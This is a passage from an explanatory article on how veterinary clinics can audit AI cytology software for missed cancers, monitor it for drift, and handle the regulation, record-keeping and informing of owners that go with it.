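| Miss rate among accepted negatives | 10 of 390 (2.6%) | 40 of 432 (9.3%) |

The clinic misses four times as many cancers, yet the laboratory confirms a larger share of the flagged cases. A vet who judged the software by the laboratory's results would think it had improved. Some of the 40 missed cancers will be found when the lumps grow, but that may take months, and the owner may have gone to another clinic by then.

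### Auditing the accepted negatives

The clinic can check the negatives it has already accepted by sending a random sample of them to the laboratory. At the end of each month, someone lists the accepted negatives and uses a random number generator to pick, say, five. The vets shouldn't choose the slides, because they would pick the interesting ones, and they shouldn't know in advance which ones will go, because they might read those more carefully. The laboratory gets each slide as an ordinary case, without the AI report.

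Auditing five cases a month gives 60 a year. If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance that the pathologist finds no cancer in any of them is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A clean audit would therefore be unlikely if the rate were 5% or more, but quite possible if it were 3%. The usual shortcut is the 3/*n* rule, which puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/*n* after *n* audited cases without a miss. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. For 60 cases, the rule gives 5%, and the exact limit is 4.9%.

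| Negatives audited | Upper limit if none is a miss | Upper limit if one is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

For a clinic with a 6% limit, 60 clean audits are enough, but a single miss puts the upper limit above 6%.

That makes the audit of 60 a harsh test. Before its stain change, the clinic in the example had a miss rate of 2.6%, comfortably within its limit, yet it would have had only about a 21% chance of completing the audit with no misses. One miss in 60 therefore doesn't prove that the software is too inaccurate, but the clinic can't yet rule that out.

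A larger audit is less likely to fail good software because it can allow some misses. With 200 negatives, the clinic could accept up to six misses and still be confident that the miss rate was under 6%. Software with a 2.6% miss rate would pass about three times in four, and software with a 9.3% rate would almost never pass. The clinic has to decide how many negatives to audit before it starts, since auditing until the figures look good gives poor software too many chances to pass.

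Few clinics will want to pay for 200 extra readings. Several clinics with the same stain, scanner and software could pool their audits, although poor results at one clinic could go unnoticed in the average. A small clinic that audits alone may have to accept a looser limit or keep checking more slides.

#### What a clean audit leaves open

Sensitivity can be poor even when the miss rate among negative reports is low. In the year before the stain change, an audit of 60 negative reports that found no misses would have been compatible with 19 misses among all 390 negatives. The software flagged 90 cancers, so it could have missed 19 of 109, or about one in six.

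An average can also hide errors in the reports that matter most. If 50 of the 60 audited slides came from soft, fatty lumps, only ten came from anything else, and ten clean results are compatible with a miss rate of 26%. It makes sense to sample the firmer or growing lumps separately and more heavily, and to report results for each group.

The pathologist will miss some cancers too. If the pathologist recognises 90% of the cancers on the audited slides, the 4.9% limit rises to 5.4%. To find tumours that the needle missed, the clinic should also contact the owners after a few months and ask whether the lump has changed.

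When an audit finds a miss, the clinic should first recall the animal, then look for the cause and tell the maker. American vets can also report product defects to the FDA on Form 1932a.

### When to test again

Five audits a month are too few to catch a sudden fault quickly. After the stain change in the example, one month's audits would have had a 38% chance of including at least one miss, and three months' audits a 77% chance. A known change, such as a change of stain, therefore needs its own test.

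| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| Software update | Rescan about 30 stored slides with known diagnoses and compare the old and new reports |
| New or repaired scanner | Rescan the same stored slides |
| New stain, or new staining times | Make two smears from each of a run of lumps, stain one each way and scan both |
| New person sampling or smearing | Compare that person's share of non-diagnostic slides with their colleagues' |
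| Different mix of animals or lumps | Audit extra negatives from the new group |

Stored slides work well for testing a software update because only the software has changed. They can't be used to test a new stain because they were prepared with the old one. Even if all 30 diagnoses stay the same after an update, up to about 10% of diagnoses on similar slides could still change, by the 3/*n* rule. The inVue leaves no slide to store, so its users need fresh samples and a laboratory to read ordinary smears made from them.

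The maker can update the software without anyone in the clinic noticing. Neal and colleagues point out that developers can keep improving this kind of software, and want laboratories to have a set procedure for releasing new versions. A clinic can at least log the version number and ask the maker to notify it of each change. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), which regulates vets in the UK, suggests further questions in *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice*, including how the developers trained the tool and whether it is still learning.

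#### Counts that reveal drift

Accuracy can also fall when nobody has knowingly changed anything, for instance because a stain is ageing or younger dogs have joined the practice. Neal and colleagues call this model drift. A few counts from the log can give early warning of it:

- the share of reports that flag a tumour
- the share of samples that are non-diagnostic
- the share of reports with no named diagnosis
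- the share of checked reports that the pathologist overrules

Before its stain change, the clinic with 500 lumps a year would have had about 27 flags a quarter, usually varying by chance between 18 and 37. Afterwards it would have had about 17, which is below that range. The quarterly count would therefore have given warning of a problem that did not show in the laboratory's confirmation rate. A monthly count would have been much less useful, because a fall from nine flags to six often happens by chance.

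A fall in flags gives a clinic reason to test the software, but it may only mean that fewer dogs had tumours. A clinic that looks at four counts every quarter makes 16 comparisons a year, and with limits this wide it should expect nearly one false alarm. While it investigates a real alarm, it can have a person check the negative results it would normally accept.

### What the software must pass before sale

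None of the three markets has a general requirement that companies prove the accuracy of this kind of veterinary software to a medicines or device regulator before selling it.

In the United States, the FDA doesn't require premarket approval for animal devices, according to its undated guidance. Companies that make only animal devices don't have to register with the agency, list their products or report problems after sale. They are responsible for ensuring their devices are safe, effective and properly labelled, and the FDA can act against a device that is misbranded or adulterated. Hologic's Genius, by contrast, needed FDA authorisation before American laboratories could use it on women's samples.

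The exemption from reporting makes local audits more important. If a hundred clinics each notice one missed tumour, the maker does not have to report the pattern to the FDA. In slides for vets, the American Association of Veterinary State Boards notes that the lack of uniform oversight allows faster innovation but may also turn veterinary medicine into a "sandbox", or testing ground, for developers.

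In the United Kingdom, neither the veterinary medicines regulator nor the medical device regulator covers veterinary analysers. The Veterinary Medicines Directorate (VMD) authorises medicines, which *Legal requirements for placing a veterinary medicine on the market*, updated in January 2026, defines as substances or combinations of substances. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, but only those intended for people, according to Vet Help Direct. MHRA's *Borderlines with medical devices and other products in Great Britain*, updated in June 2026, adds that products outside the device rules must still be safe for their intended purpose under other laws. An analyser can comply with those laws and still misread mast cells.

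The government's *Summary of responses to the Call for Evidence* (2025) records comments that vets could be using unregulated devices without any evidence that they work, which could be a concern as AI spreads. In a policy dated December 2025 and published the following month, the British Veterinary Association (BVA) found no UK AI legislation specific to the veterinary sector. The BVA wants the RCVS and the VMD to actively regulate veterinary AI tools, and reports that both are looking at the subject.

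EU rules on medical devices and diagnostic tests exclude products intended solely for animals, according to rapath's unofficial guide, *What is not a medical device?* National rules vary. *Note on the regulation of veterinary medical devices in the EU* describes how the same product could be regulated as a medicine in one member state, as a veterinary device in another, and not at all in a third, although national laws may have changed since. The EU's AI Act is a separate law, so a clinic in the EU should ask the maker in writing how it classifies the analyser under both the Act and national law.

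Voluntary disclosure may fill part of the gap. In June 2026, a British group led by the RCVS and the company Digital Practice asked vets to comment on a draft framework (Vet Times, 2026). Its 23 principles set out what AI providers should disclose, including information on risk and human oversight. RCVS's *Transparency Alliance consults the veterinary professions on responsible AI framework* gave 6 July as the closing date for comments. BVA already recommends that clinics ask makers whether they have published validation studies, whether their training data match the proposed use, and whether the clinic can try the software first.

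### Responsibility, records and owners

The professional bodies agree that the vet remains responsible for the decision. AAVSB (2025) warns that the lack of federal approval may mislead vets into thinking that no rules apply. It places responsibility for appropriate use entirely on the licensed professional, whose decisions the state boards regulate.

The RCVS takes the same position in advice that its *Standards and Advice* (2026) dates to between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. It considers delegating a clinical decision wholly to AI inappropriate and wants a person "in the loop" who takes responsibility. It says vets should examine the output as critically as they would a research paper, asking whether it makes sense and what its limits are.

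The RCVS doesn't discuss whether a vet may accept a cytology finding when nobody has looked at the cells. Its advice seems to allow this if the vet has weighed the report against the sample, the lump and the software's known limits. Clicking "Finalize" on every report would be hard to defend. BVA is stricter about automation, which it would confine to administrative or clearly low-risk tasks that don't need professional oversight. Deciding that a lump is harmless is a clinical judgement, so under that policy the vet has to make it, with the report as one piece of evidence.

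Neither body specifies what to record for AI cytology. The RCVS requires clear, accurate and detailed notes and warns against pasting in computer-generated lists of irrelevant diagnoses. Neal and colleagues recommend an audit trail that shows later changes, such as a retest. A useful entry for an AI report would give the finding, the reason for accepting or overruling it, the software version, and who, if anyone, looked at the cells. The same entry provides most of the information the clinic needs for its audits.

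The bodies differ on what owners should be told. The California Veterinary Medical Association (CVMA) advises vets who use AI to obtain informed consent. AAVSB asks for full transparency about AI use but for consent only "when appropriate". BVA wants vets to be open about when and how AI has contributed to a decision, but leaves the decision on whether to seek consent to each practice's policy. The RCVS advice on openness concerns how AI processes clients' data and doesn't specifically mention telling an owner that software read the sample.

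In a few seconds, a vet can tell the owner that a computer program found only fat cells, that nobody has examined them yet, that a pathologist could do so for a fee, and that the dog should come back if the lump grows or hardens. The owner can then decide whether to pay for a pathologist and knows which changes to watch for.
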